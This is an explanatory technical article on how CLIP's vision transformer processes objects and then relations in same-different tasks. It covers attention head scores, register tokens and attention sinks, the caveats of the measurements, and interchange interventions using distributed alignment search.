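# Two-stage processing of objects and relations in CLIP's vision encoder

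## Vision transformers, CLIP and the same-different tasks

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, is a pair of neural networks, one for images and one for text, trained to match pictures with their captions. In several versions, the image network, called the vision encoder, is a vision transformer (ViT), which cuts an image into square patches and processes them as a sequence of vectors. In *Beyond the Doors of Perception*, Lepori, Tartaglini and colleagues (2024) trained such encoders further to judge whether the objects in an image are the same or different, then examined how the trained networks do this. They found two stages in CLIP. In the early layers, which they call the perceptual stage, the vectors for an object's patches mostly take in information from other patches of the same object. From around the middle of the network, in the relational stage, an object's vectors take in information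 from the object it is being compared with.

The finding is relevant to an old dispute about whether neural networks can compute a relation between two things regardless of what they look like, or only store the appearance of labelled examples.

### Patches, tokens and the residual stream

In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) built the vision transformer by giving a transformer, a network designed for text, image patches instead of words. The most relevant version here is ViT-B/16, where "B" stands for the base size and 16 is the width of a patch in pixels. A 224 by 224 pixel image is split into a 14 by 14 grid of 196 patches. A learned linear map turns each patch's pixel values into a vector of 768 numbers, called a token. The network then adds a second learned vector to each token to encode the patch's position in the image, since the tokens would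 otherwise have no order.

The model also adds a CLS token (short for "class"), which doesn't correspond to any patch. It gathers information from the other tokens as they pass through the network, and its final state serves as the summary of the image. With the CLS token, ViT-B/16 handles 197 tokens. ViT-B/32 uses larger patches of 32 by 32 pixels, so it has only 49 patches and 50 tokens.

The tokens pass through 12 layers, numbered 0 to 11. A layer never replaces a token. It computes an update and adds it to what is already there, in two steps:

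$$\mathbf{z}' = \mathbf{z} + \text{MSA}(\text{LN}(\mathbf{z})), \qquad \mathbf{z}_{\text{next}} = \mathbf{z}' + \text{MLP}(\text{LN}(\mathbf{z}'))$$

Here $\mathbf{z}$ is the set of all tokens, LN rescales each vector, MSA is multi-head self-attention and MLP is a small two-layer network. Researchers call the running vector for each token its residual stream, because every layer adds to it and later layers can use what was added. The MLP and the rescaling work on each token separately. Only attention moves information between patches, so a study of how a network relates two objects starts there.

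### One row of attention

Each layer of ViT-B/16 has 12 attention heads working in parallel. A head computes a query, a key and a value from every token, each a shorter vector of 64 numbers. To update token $i$, the head scores every token $j$ by taking the dot product of the query of $i$ and the key of $j$ and dividing it by 8, the square root of 64. The softmax function exponentiates the scores and divides each exponential by their sum, which gives positive weights that add up to 1. The head then outputs the weighted average of all the values.

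Suppose an image had only five tokens: two from object A, two from object B and one from the blank background. The row of weights for token A1 might look like this (the scores are invented for illustration).

| | A1 | A2 | B1 | B2 | Background |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Exponential | 2.72 | 7.39 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.37 |
| Weight | 0.22 | 0.59 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.03 |

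Tokens of object A receive 0.22 + 0.59 = 0.81 of the attention, tokens of object B 0.16 and the background 0.03. In this head, A1 collects information mainly from its own object, which is within-object attention. If the scores had been 0, 0, 2, 1 and −1, object B would have received 0.81 of the attention, and the head would mainly carry information between the objects. A real row in ViT-B/16 has 197 entries, and the network computes 197 such rows in each of its 144 heads.

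The architecture doesn't fix an order for the two patterns, so if a network processes objects first and relations afterwards, it learned that order in training. A transformer head can connect opposite corners of the image in layer 0, whereas a convolutional neural network (CNN), the older standard design for vision, combines neighbouring pixels first and can relate distant regions only in its deeper layers. Dosovitskiy and colleagues measured how far attention reaches in vision transformers and found that some heads in the lowest layers already attended across much of the image, while others attended mostly near their own patch. The average reach grew with depth.

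### What CLIP learned from

Radford, Kim and colleagues trained CLIP on 400 million images with accompanying text from the internet (*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, 2021). To cover a wide range of subjects, they searched for text containing any of 500,000 queries and kept at most 20,000 pairs per query. Their first network had to produce the caption word by word and learned slowly, so they switched to the easier problem of deciding which caption belongs to which image.

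Training proceeds in batches. The image encoder maps each of $N$ images to a vector, the text encoder maps each of the $N$ captions to a vector in the same space, and the network computes the cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between two vectors) for all $N \times N$ combinations. Write $s_{ij}$ for the similarity of image $i$ and caption $j$, multiplied by a learned scaling factor. The loss is

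$$L = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ij}}} + \log\frac{e^{s_{ii}}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ji}}}\right]$$

The left-hand term is small when image $i$ fits its own caption better than any other caption in the batch, and the right-hand term is small when caption $i$ fits its own image better than any other image. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 pairs, so each step compared every image with 32,767 wrong captions, and they went through the dataset 32 times. The objective doesn't explicitly require comparing objects within an image, so any ability CLIP has to do this must come indirectly, through captions that depend on such comparisons.

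Lepori and colleagues set CLIP beside encoders with the same kind of architecture and other pretraining objectives:

- Supervised ImageNet training teaches a network to assign photographs to fixed categories such as "barn owl" or "airplane".
- DINO, from Caron, Touvron and colleagues (2021), in *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers*, uses no labels and trains a "student" network to reproduce the output of a "teacher", a slowly moving average of the student's own past weights, on a different crop of the same image.
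- *DINOv2* (2023) extends DINO to 142 million curated images and adds an objective, taken from a method called iBOT, in which the student must match the teacher on patches hidden from it.
- Masked autoencoding (MAE) hides a large share of the patches and trains the network to reconstruct them from the rest.

### Why researchers test "same" and "different"

An image classifier can often succeed by associating visual features with labels, such as a pale, heart-shaped face with "barn owl", but no particular feature indicates that two objects are the same. Two blue triangles are the same, as are two red circles, but a blue triangle and a red circle are different. Matthew Ricci, a machine-learning researcher at Brown University, told Quanta Magazine (2021) that no simpler question about a picture is independent of the particular shapes and colours in it, which made the relation a good test of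 a network's limits. Many animals handle the relation easily. Honeybees can learn it, and newborn ducklings pick it up from a single example.

CNNs did badly at same-different tasks. In *Not-So-CLEVR*, Kim, Ricci and Serre (2018) trained nine CNNs, with two to six convolutional layers, on each of the 23 problems of the Synthetic Visual Reasoning Test, a set of line drawings in which two classes of image differ by an abstract rule. The networks could learn most problems about spatial arrangement, such as whether one shape lies between two others, but their accuracy was uniformly lower on problems about sameness. The hardest sameness problem is to tell whether one shape is the mirror image of the other. People work it out from about six examples on average, but Ricci, Kim and Serre (2018) report in *Same-different problems strain convolutional neural networks* that the best network was still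 near chance after a million.

The drawings differed from problem to problem, so something other than the rule could have caused the gap. Ricci and colleagues therefore made new images of small random bit patterns and labelled the same images in two ways, by whether the patterns lay side by side or one above the other, and by whether they matched. The CNN learned the spatial rule at once in every run. On the same-different rule, more than half of the runs never rose above chance once the image was wider than 60 pixels. Enlarging the patterns did not have this effect. The researchers took this as a sign that the network builds templates that subtract one region of the image from another, with a separate template for every relative position of the two items. On this account, a larger image allows more relative positions than the network has templates to cover.

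Kim and colleagues' most suggestive result was that the same-different task became trivial for a network that received each object in its own channel. They concluded that the missing step is picking out objects, and that this presumably needs feedback mechanisms, such as attention and perceptual grouping, which feedforward networks lack. The two-stage finding in CLIP is interesting because a vision transformer is also feedforward. Unlike attention in the psychological sense, its self-attention involves no feedback from later layers to earlier ones.

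The strong reading of the 2018 results did not last. In 2021 Funke and colleagues, in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, repeated the experiment with ResNet-50, a CNN of 50 layers, which solved the same-different problems. But their test images came from the same generator as the training images. Puebla and Bowers (2022), in *Can deep convolutional neural networks support relational reasoning in the same-different task?*, drew nine new sets of images that kept the rule and changed the look. They scored networks by the probability that a random "same" image gets a higher output than a random "different" one, where 0.5 is guessing. ResNet-50 scored above 0.9 on the original drawings and stayed strong on the sets that resembled them most. On coloured outlines, filled shapes, bent lines and arrows it dropped to 0.7 or below. Training on all the other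 sets and testing on the one left out helped in general, yet every network still did poorly on the bent lines. A network that had acquired the rule itself should not care whether a shape is an outline or filled in, and Puebla and Bowers judged the relation to be beyond the CNNs of the day. (That verdict has since weakened too: *Convolutional Neural Networks Can (Meta-)Learn the Same-Different Relation* (2025) reports success with meta-learning, in which a network trains across many small tasks so as to adapt quickly to a new one.)

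CLIP's encoder was the one that passed this kind of test. In *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations*, Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues (2023) attached a linear classifier to pretrained networks and fine-tuned all the weights on one of four kinds of object: random closed squiggles, handwritten characters, coloured and textured shapes, or photographs of real objects. They then tested each network on objects it hadn't been trained on. CLIP's ViT-B/16, fine-tuned only on squiggles, averaged 97.8% on the other three kinds. CLIP's ResNet-50, which had the same pretraining but an older architecture, averaged 83.9%.

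How well the relation carried over depended heavily on the training images. The same ViT fine-tuned on photographs scored 50.0% on squiggles, which is chance. Colour explains at least part of this. After fine-tuning on coloured shapes, CLIP's ViT answered "same" for 89% of the pairs that matched in colour and texture but differed in shape. When colour and texture are enough to tell most pairs apart, training does little to make the network compare shapes, and shape is all that distinguishes squiggles. Luck also played a part, since one of the five squiggle-trained runs generalised much worse than the rest.

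Tartaglini and colleagues also had to rule out pixel matching. In their training images, "same" objects were identical pixel for pixel, so a network could in principle succeed by matching tiny fragments. They rendered 1,024 scenes of three-dimensional objects on a table, rotated and lit so that no two objects shared their pixels. The CLIP ViTs reached a median accuracy of 80 to 90% on these scenes without further training, which pixel matching cannot explain. Since quite different internal procedures can produce the same answers, it was still unclear how the models compared the objects, and Lepori and colleagues set out to investigate this.

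### The two tasks of the main study

In the discrimination task, each image shows two objects on a white background. The label is "same" if the objects match in both shape and colour, and "different" otherwise. A red star beside a blue star counts as "different", as does a red star beside a red cross.

The relational match-to-sample task (RMTS) comes from research on animals and children, and children under six struggle with it. Each image contains four objects in two pairs. The "display" pair is always in the top left corner, and the "sample" pair can be anywhere else. The network has to decide whether the two pairs show the same relation.

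An RMTS image might contain a display pair of two red stars and a sample pair of a blue cross and a green cross. The stars match in shape and colour, so the display pair is "same". The crosses match only in shape, so the sample pair is "different". Because the two relations differ, the image is labelled "different". If an orange star replaces one of the red ones, the display pair also becomes "different" and the label changes to "same", even though no two objects in the image are identical. Counting matches between individual objects therefore does not give the right answer here. The natural way to solve the task is to classify each pair as "same" or "different" and then compare the results, which makes RMTS a better place than the discrimination task to look for an internal representation of sameness itself.

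Both tasks use 16 shapes and 16 colours, which combine into 256 objects. The colours are deliberately noisy. For red, each pixel's red, green and blue values come from bell curves centred on 233, 30 and 90, with a standard deviation of 10. Lepori and colleagues drew new values for every object in every image, so two red stars never have identical pixels and comparing single pixels is not a reliable shortcut.

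Lepori and colleagues also aligned the objects with the patch grid. Each object measures about 28 by 28 pixels and sits at a random position within a 32 by 32 square, which covers four patches in ViT-B/16 and one in ViT-B/32. It is therefore always clear which tokens belong to which object. In ViT-B/16, eight of the 196 patches in a discrimination image contain part of an object, and the rest are blank. This makes the analysis easier, because methods for studying the internals of networks were developed mainly for language models, whose inputs come in discrete units. In photographs, object edges cut through patches and a patch can contain parts of two objects, so it is important that the researchers also tested their networks on photorealistic scenes.

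### Fine-tuning and CLIP's accuracy

For each task, Lepori and colleagues generated 6,400 training images, half "same" and half "different", along with validation and test sets of equal size. They fine-tuned every encoder for 200 epochs, or passes through the training images. On held-out test images, CLIP ViT-B/16 was correct 99.3% of the time in the discrimination task and 98.3% in RMTS, where guessing gives 50%. Pretraining was essential for RMTS, since the same architecture stayed at chance when it started from random weights.

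These test images contain new pairings and positions of familiar shapes and colours. CLIP ViT-B/32 scored 99.6% in discrimination and 97.4% in RMTS on the standard test sets, and 95.8% and 90.5% on a harder test where both the shapes and the colours were new. CLIP ViT-B/16 got 93.9% of the discrimination judgements right on the photorealistic scenes, with no training on such images. The network under study therefore solves these tasks well, though the drop on RMTS suggests that its handling of the more abstract relation still depends a little on the objects it was trained with.

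All of the networks in the main analyses had gone through this fine-tuning, so the results do not directly describe CLIP as OpenAI released it. The fine-tuning was brief, with 200 passes through 6,400 images making 1.28 million presentations, a ten-thousandth of the 12.8 billion in CLIP's original training. But it trained the networks only on the same-different task, and could have reshaped their layers to suit it. There is some evidence that the released encoder could already support this task. Tartaglini and colleagues trained linear probes, simple classifiers that leave the encoder unchanged, on the output of the original CLIP ViT-B/16. The probes classified pairs as "same" or "different" with a median accuracy between 80 and 100%, depending on the kind of object. The output therefore contains the information before any fine-tuning, but probing the output does not show how the encoder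 computes it.

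## Measuring attention within and between objects

Lepori and colleagues studied how the fine-tuned CLIP encoders compare objects by measuring which tokens an object's tokens attend to in each attention head. Their claim that CLIP works in two stages is based first on this measurement.

### The head score

Lepori and colleagues score each attention head from 0 to 1 by how much of the attention from an object's tokens goes to tokens outside that object. They call heads with scores near 0 "local" and heads with scores near 1 "global".

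To compute the score, the researchers recorded every head's attention weights on 500 "same" and 500 "different" images. Let $O_k$ be the tokens of object $k$, let $P$ be all the patch tokens (so not CLS), and let $A_{ij}$ be the weight that token $i$ gives to token $j$. The share of attention that leaves object $k$ is

$$g_k = \frac{\sum_{i \in O_k}\sum_{j \in P \setminus O_k} A_{ij}}{\sum_{i \in O_k}\sum_{j \in P} A_{ij}}$$

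An image with two objects gives two such shares. The larger one is the head's score for that image, and the final score is the average over all 1,000 images:

$$S = \frac{1}{1000}\sum_{n=1}^{1000}\max\left(g_1^{(n)},\, g_2^{(n)}\right)$$

Because of the maximum, a head counts as local on an image only if the attention from each object stays within that object. The following example uses invented numbers and two images instead of 1,000.

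| Attention from | To own object | To other object | To background | Share that leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image 1, star | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Image 1, cross | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Image 2, star | 0.90 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| Image 2, circle | 0.86 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.14 |

The head scores 0.30 on the first image and 0.14 on the second, which averages to 0.22, so it is fairly local.

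A high score is less informative than a low one because it doesn't distinguish attention to the other object from attention to the background. Suppose one head sends 5% of an object's attention to the object itself, 90% to the other object and 5% to the background, while another head sends 5%, 2% and 93%, respectively. Both score 0.95, although only the first could be comparing the objects.

In ViT-B/16 an object covers 4 of the 196 patches. A head that spread its attention evenly across patches would put 2% on the object itself, 2% on the other object and 96% on the background, for a score of 0.98. The percentages are the same in ViT-B/32, where an object covers one patch of 49. A low score therefore requires highly concentrated attention, but a head can score close to 1 without favoring any patches.

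The formula above leaves CLS out of both the total and the "elsewhere" part, but the wording in Lepori and colleagues would also fit a version that keeps CLS in the total. The choice could change the score considerably. If an object's tokens give 80% of their attention to CLS, 5% to their own object and 15% to other patches, the "elsewhere" share is 0.75 in the first version and 0.15 in the second. Since the researchers plot within-object attention as 1 minus the score, the second version would count attention to CLS as within-object attention.

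This could especially affect the early layers, where within-object attention appears strongest. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) studied attention sinks, tokens that draw a disproportionate amount of attention from all over the image. In a large model from OpenCLIP, an open-source reimplementation of CLIP, the main sink in the early layers was CLS, and patch tokens took over deeper in the network. That model is bigger than the ones in the main study and has different weights, so the same may not hold for those models.

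### Where attention peaks in CLIP

A heatmap of all 144 scores in CLIP ViT-B/16 shows mostly local heads in the first half of the network and mostly global heads in the second, with a fairly abrupt change in between. Lepori and colleagues also drew line charts that split global attention into attention to the other object and attention to the background. For RMTS, they added a line for attention between pairs.

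Each point on these lines shows the highest value among the 12 heads in that layer. A high point means that at least one head shows the pattern consistently across the images, but the other 11 may not. Within a layer, the points on different lines can come from different heads, so their values don't have to add up to 1.

In the discrimination task, within-object attention peaks at layer 3 and stays strong through layer 6. Between-object attention rises steadily over the same layers and peaks at layer 6. The two stages therefore overlap, with some heads already attending between objects during the perceptual stage. Attention to the background starts rising around layer 4 and peaks at layer 10.

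In RMTS, within-object attention again peaks at layer 3, but between-object attention peaks at layer 5 instead of layer 6. Between-pair attention peaks next, followed by attention to the background. This order is consistent with a network that judges each pair before comparing the two. In both tasks, within-object and between-object attention peak at the same layers in CLIP ViT-B/32 as in ViT-B/16, although within-object attention stays high for longer in ViT-B/32.

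After layer 6, nearly all the attention that leaves an object goes to the background. Strong between-object attention therefore occurs only around layers 5 and 6, followed by some between-pair attention in RMTS. Most global heads in the second half of the network do not compare objects, at least not through attention from one object's tokens to the other's, so the name "relational stage" fits the first layer or two of that half much better than the rest.

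Lepori and colleagues also see a loose parallel with the visual cortex, where activity first passes from lower to higher areas to form representations of the image, and feedback connections then support reasoning about relations. Only the order of the stages is similar, since CLIP has no feedback connections.

### Four heads on one image

Averages over 1,000 images give little information about what a head does on a single image, so Lepori and colleagues picked four heads at random from different depths and plotted their attention on one discrimination image. Each of the two objects has four tokens, so each head's plot is an 8 by 8 grid of attention weights.

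In layer 1, head 5 connects the tokens of each object from left to right. Other heads there connect them from right to left or from top to bottom. The researchers interpret these as low-level comparisons between the parts of an object. Similar heads are common in vision transformers. In *Teaching Matters*, Walmer, Suri and colleagues (2022) compared six ways of training the same architecture and in every case found heads that attend to a neighbouring patch in one fixed direction, which they call Offset Local Attention Heads. They think vision transformers need such heads because, unlike CNNs, these models have no built-in way to check whether two features are next to each other in a particular arrangement.

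A head of this kind doesn't have to respond to objects. If every token attended to the patch on its right, the two left-hand tokens of a four-patch object would attend to the object, and the two right-hand tokens would attend to patches beyond its edge. The score would be about 0.5. The 8 by 8 grid leaves out the background patches, so it would show only the half of the pattern that stays inside the object.

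By layer 5, in head 9, every token of an object attends to all four tokens of that object. Lepori and colleagues take this to mean that the four tokens' representations have become similar and that the model now treats the object as a whole. The attention pattern is compatible with that, but it doesn't measure how similar the representations are.

Head 11 in layer 6 connects the two objects, and between-object attention peaks in that layer. The interpretation of head 6 in layer 10 is more tentative. The object and background tokens may be storing information, possibly the final classification. The grid is least informative for this head because it omits the 188 blank patches, which receive most of the attention in the late layers. The example covers only four of 144 heads and one image, so it makes the proposed algorithm easier to picture but adds little evidence for it.

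### What the late attention to the background does

Lepori and colleagues suggest that after layer 6 the processing may have moved into register tokens. The idea comes from *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023), which found that some patch tokens in large vision transformers become vectors about ten times as long as the others. In the largest DINOv2 model, these high-norm tokens were about 2% of all tokens and began to stand out around layer 15 of 40. They tended to appear on patches that looked just like their neighbours, often in uniform background.

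Linear probes showed that high-norm tokens hold different information from ordinary ones. A probe predicted a token's position in the image with 41.7% accuracy for ordinary tokens, but only 22.8% for high-norm tokens. A classifier that used a single token to recognise types of aircraft was 79.1% accurate with a high-norm token and 17.1% accurate with an ordinary one. Darcet and colleagues concluded that the network finds patches with little information in them and reuses their tokens to store information about the whole image. When they trained networks with a few extra blank tokens, which they named registers, high-norm tokens no longer appeared among the image tokens.

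Lepori and colleagues' images would suit this mechanism, since each discrimination image has 188 plain white patches. The timing also fits. In *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025) studied OpenCLIP's ViT-B/16, which has the same architecture as the main CLIP model but different weights. On ordinary photographs, fewer than ten neurons in the MLP of layer 6 were responsible for the high-norm tokens that appeared after it. These tokens then began to attract strong attention from CLS. In the fine-tuned CLIP, the objects' attention turns to the background at about the same depth. When Jiang and colleagues set these neurons to zero, the model's accuracy on ImageNet fell by about 20%. Moving the neurons' activity to an added blank token left accuracy unchanged, so the network relies on the stored values but not on where they are in the image.

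However, attention to the background is weak evidence for registers. In *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026) repeated the earlier experiments on more models and found that tokens can attract heavy attention without having high norms. This may have happened in the main study, where Lepori and colleagues found relatively high attention to the background throughout the base-size DINOv2 and suggested registers as the reason. Both Darcet and colleagues and Baxevanakis and colleagues reported that this model has no high-norm tokens.

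The evidence is stronger for CLIP itself. Baxevanakis and colleagues found high-norm tokens in the base-size OpenCLIP model. A classifier given one of these tokens reached 69.5% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 59.2% for an ordinary token and 75.8% for the CLS token.

The late pattern could also have a more mundane explanation. Attention weights must add up to 1, so a head with nothing useful to contribute on a given image must still put its attention somewhere. It can do so harmlessly by attending to a token whose value vector is close to zero. Fesser and colleagues found such tokens, called attention sinks, in the largest DINOv2 model, along with other sinks that add a substantial shared vector to many tokens. The two kinds can't be distinguished from attention maps alone, but they respond differently to intervention. Setting the sink's value to zero changed the final patch representations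 very little for the first kind and a lot for the second. Even the second kind may not carry much information about the image, because replacing its value with that of a sink from a different image had a much smaller effect than replacing it with an ordinary token's value.

*What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* (2026), a study of the CLIP encoders inside multimodal language models, found that CLIP's high-norm tokens are very similar from one image to the next, which suggests that they are mostly redundant and don't summarise the picture. Despite the apparent conflict, both this finding and the 69.5% that Baxevanakis and colleagues obtained can hold if the tokens share one large component and differ from image to image in a smaller one, because a linear classifier can learn to ignore the shared part.

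The direction of information flow is a further problem for the register explanation. When an object's tokens attend to the background, information moves from the background into the object. A background token would have to attend to the object to store something about it, but the head score measures only the attention of the objects' own tokens. The line charts are compatible with objects reading from registers, but they don't show that anything is written there. They also leave out what CLS attends to, although the output depends on it.

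One could test these explanations by replacing the values of the background tokens in the late layers and checking whether the same-different judgements change. The main study does not include this test, so what the network does between layer 7 and its output is still largely unknown.

### The photorealistic scenes

The peaks could have resulted from using flat shapes on white, which are unusual inputs for a network trained on internet photographs. To check, Lepori and colleagues rendered 1,024 images in Blender, a 3D modelling program, using 16 objects that differ in shape, texture and colour. The objects form 16 "same" pairs and 16 "different" pairs, and each pair appears in eight random arrangements on a table, seen from four camera angles. The objects vary in their distance from the camera and sometimes partly hide one another. Each is also turned by a random angle, which changes the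 appearance of 11 of the 16.

In CLIP ViT-B/16, which was correct on 93.9% of these scenes without further training, attention again peaked at layer 3 within objects, layer 6 between objects and layer 10 for the background. The early layers attended more to the background than they did with the flat shapes, probably because these backgrounds are textured, while the earlier ones were plain white.

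So the sequence doesn't depend on blank backgrounds or on objects that fit neatly into the patch grid. But it doesn't guarantee correct answers, since DINOv2 showed a similar though looser sequence on the same scenes and scored 48%, about chance.

### Objects or just distance?

The idea of sorting heads by how far they reach is older than the head score. Dosovitskiy and colleagues called their measure of reach "attention distance", and Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021), in *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?*, used it to compare layers in more detail. If $d_{ij}$ is the distance in pixels between patches $i$ and $j$, and $n$ is the number of patches, a head's attention distance on one image is

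$$D = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\sum_{j} A_{ij}\, d_{ij}$$

Raghu and colleagues averaged this over 5,000 images and again found both short-range and long-range heads in the lowest layers, but only long-range ones in the highest.

Lepori and colleagues note the similarity to their own result and point out that they define "local" by objects instead of distance. In their images, however, the two definitions nearly coincide. In ViT-B/16, each object occupies a block of two by two patches, so no token is more than 23 pixels from any other token of its object. Evenly spread attention in a 224-pixel image would average a distance of about 117 pixels. A head that attends within objects must therefore be short-range.

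A head can also have a high share of within-object attention without taking any account of what the patches contain. If its attention depended only on distance, falling off along a bell curve with a standard deviation of 8 pixels, about 80% of an object's attention would land on the object itself. A token that attends only to itself would score 100%, even though no information passes between patches, and Walmer and colleagues found heads that do almost exactly this. Lepori and colleagues acknowledge, when discussing their training experiments, that a token attending to itself counts as within-object attention.

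In ViT-B/32, an object occupies a single patch, so "within-object attention" can only mean a token attending to itself. Yet within-object attention peaks at layer 3, just as in ViT-B/16. The agreement between the two models therefore can't support the idea that the early layers join an object's patches together. It fits equally well with early layers in which tokens attend mostly to themselves or their immediate surroundings, while other parts of the network compute shape and colour.

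Released CLIP shows much the same profile on ordinary photographs. Walmer and colleagues measured attention distance in a CLIP ViT-B/16 that had no same-different training. The distance was fairly long in the first layers, dropped around layers 2 to 5 (in the numbering used here), and then rose until every head in the last layers was long-range. From the middle of the network onwards, many heads concentrated on sparse, repeating patterns of patches that seemed to have no spatial meaning. The shift from short-range to long-range attention, and perhaps the late turn to the background, therefore probably comes from CLIP's original training, and fine-tuning may have had little to do with it. This makes it safer to draw conclusions about CLIP in general, but it also means that a large part of the two-stage profile can appear without any task that involves comparing objects.

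Between-object attention is harder to explain by position in the discrimination task, where objects are placed at random and a head cannot find the other object by attending a fixed distance in a fixed direction. The head has to respond to what is in the patches. On a white background, it might only need to detect patches that aren't blank, since the other object is the only thing outside a token's own object. This simple explanation is less likely because the peak stays at layer 6 in the photorealistic scenes, which have textured surroundings. In RMTS, a head could also rely partly on position to find the display pair, which is always in the top left corner.

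To separate the effect of shared objects on attention from that of distance, one can compare pairs of patches that are equally far apart and check whether attention is stronger when both patches belong to the same object. In *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025) plotted attention weights with patch distance marked and found that the weights correlate with an internal signal for whether two patches share an object.

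*I Walk the Line* (Tartaglini and Lepori, 2026), a later paper by two researchers from the main study, used a more controlled test. It measured how much neighbouring patches attend to a patch on the edge of a shape, first when the patch completes the outline and then when it is rotated so that the outline breaks. Rotating the patch rearranges its pixels but doesn't change its distance from its neighbours. In seven pretrained encoders, including both sizes of CLIP, some heads attended clearly more to the patch when the outline was continuous, and most of these heads were in the first four layers. Early attention in CLIP therefore depends on more than distance, but these experiments don't show how much of the within-object peak at layer 3 comes from such heads.

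### What the measurements leave open about cause

Lepori and colleagues measured the heads' attention but did not switch any heads off, so their evidence for staged attention in CLIP is correlational. The network solves the task with this pattern present, but it might give the same answers without it. A large attention weight also doesn't guarantee that much information moves, because a head multiplies each weight by a value vector. A weight of 0.8 on a value vector of length 0.1 contributes 0.08, while a weight of 0.2 on one of length 5 contributes 1.0 (again with invented numbers). The peak at layer 6 shows where the objects' tokens attend but doesn't measure how much they receive.

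The newer study provides some causal evidence for the early layers. Tartaglini and Lepori took the five heads that responded most strongly to continuous outlines and replaced each head's output with its average, which removes image-specific information. They then measured how accurately a probe could still classify whether two patches belonged to the same object. The probe generally lost more accuracy on intact shapes than on scrambled versions. Each model typically had at least one layer where this difference was larger than when they did the same to randomly chosen heads from the same layers. They call the result positive but somewhat preliminary, partly because many models have more than five heads that respond to continuous outlines, and some of the random sets probably included a few.

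That experiment concerns grouping patches into objects, in encoders that had not been fine-tuned for same-different judgements. The equivalent test for the heads that connect the two objects around layers 5 and 6 would be to remove them from the fine-tuned CLIP and see whether its accuracy falls to chance. Lepori and colleagues instead trained new networks with a loss that rewards the staged attention pattern, and in CLIP they changed the content of an object's tokens in the residual stream without altering the heads.

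## Testing whether early layers hold separate shape and colour information

Attention weights show which tokens a head attends to, but not what information it takes from them or what the MLPs then do with it. The within-object peak at layer 3 could look the same whether CLIP's early layers were computing an object's colour, its outline, both or neither. A linear probe can show that a token contains information about colour, but the network may never use it. Testing whether the fine-tuned CLIP relies on a property in its judgement requires changing that property inside the network and checking whether the answer changes.

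Lepori and colleagues tested whether early layers hold separate shape and colour information using interchange interventions. In an interchange intervention, the researcher runs the network on two images, a base and a source, replaces part of the base run's internal state at some layer with the matching part from the source run, and then runs the remaining layers. If the replaced part holds an object's colour, the network should produce the output it would give if the base object had the source object's colour.

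### The algorithm behind the test

To check the network's answers after an edit, one needs an explicit algorithm that gives the expected ones. For the discrimination task, Lepori and colleagues assume three steps:

1. Extract the shape and the colour of each object.
2. Compare the two shapes, and compare the two colours.
3. Answer "same" if both comparisons find a match, and "different" otherwise.

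Suppose the base image shows a blue star beside a red star. The algorithm outputs "different" because the colours don't match. Changing only the first object's colour to red changes the algorithm's output to "same". The edit to the network succeeds if the network's output also changes to "same", and the share of edits that succeed is the interchange intervention accuracy. In RMTS, the assumed algorithm applies these steps to each pair and then compares the two results.

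The algorithm doesn't specify where the network represents colour. Each token in ViT-B/16 has a residual stream of 768 numbers, and there is no reason to expect that, say, the first 50 hold only colour. Networks often represent a property as a direction in the space of these numbers, i.e. a weighted combination of many of them. Each number then contributes to several properties, so copying single numbers from one image to another can change several properties at once.

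### Rotating the state before the swap

Distributed alignment search (DAS) gets around this by changing coordinates. It multiplies the state by a matrix $R$, swaps some of the new coordinates, and then undoes the multiplication. In the version that Lepori and colleagues used, the edited state is

$$\hat{\mathbf{h}} = R^{-1}\left[(1-\mathbf{m})\odot R\,\mathbf{h}_{\text{base}} + \mathbf{m}\odot R\,\mathbf{h}_{\text{source}}\right]$$

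Here $\mathbf{h}_{\text{base}}$ and $\mathbf{h}_{\text{source}}$ are the residual streams of a token in the two runs, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The mask $\mathbf{m}$ has a one for each coordinate taken from the source and a zero for each coordinate kept from the base. The matrix $R$ is orthogonal, so it rotates or reflects the space and can be inverted exactly.

Here is an example with three numbers instead of 768, all of them invented. Let

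$$R = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0.8 & 0 \\ -0.8 & 0.6 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

and suppose that the first rotated coordinate stands for colour (5 for blue, 10 for red), the second for shape (5 for a star, 10 for a cross) and the third for something else, such as position.

| | Residual stream | Rotated: colour, shape, other |
|---|---|---|
| Base object, a blue star | −1, 7, 2 | 5, 5, 2 |
| Source object, a red cross | −2, 14, 7 | 10, 10, 7 |
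| Base object after the colour swap | 2, 11, 2 | 10, 5, 2 |

The base object's colour coordinate, for instance, is 0.6 × (−1) + 0.8 × 7 = 5. With the mask (1, 0, 0), only this coordinate comes from the source, and the result is a red star in its old position. Copying the second number of the residual stream without rotating would give −1, 14, 2. In rotated coordinates that is 10.6, 9.2, 2, so the colour would have changed, but the shape would also have moved most of the way to a cross.

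In a real network nobody knows $R$ and $\mathbf{m}$ in advance. DAS learns them by gradient descent while the network's own weights stay fixed, using the loss

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \log p\left(c_k \mid \hat{\mathbf{h}}_k\right) + \lambda \lVert \mathbf{m} \rVert_0$$

where $c_k$ is the answer that the assumed algorithm gives after the $k$-th change, $p$ is the probability that the edited network assigns to this answer, and $\lVert \mathbf{m} \rVert_0$ is the number of ones in the mask. With $\lambda$ set to 0.001, the second term mildly favours edits that touch few directions. A jump from zero to one has no useful gradient, so the mask starts out with fractions, which become sharper over the course of training and snap to zero or one for the test.

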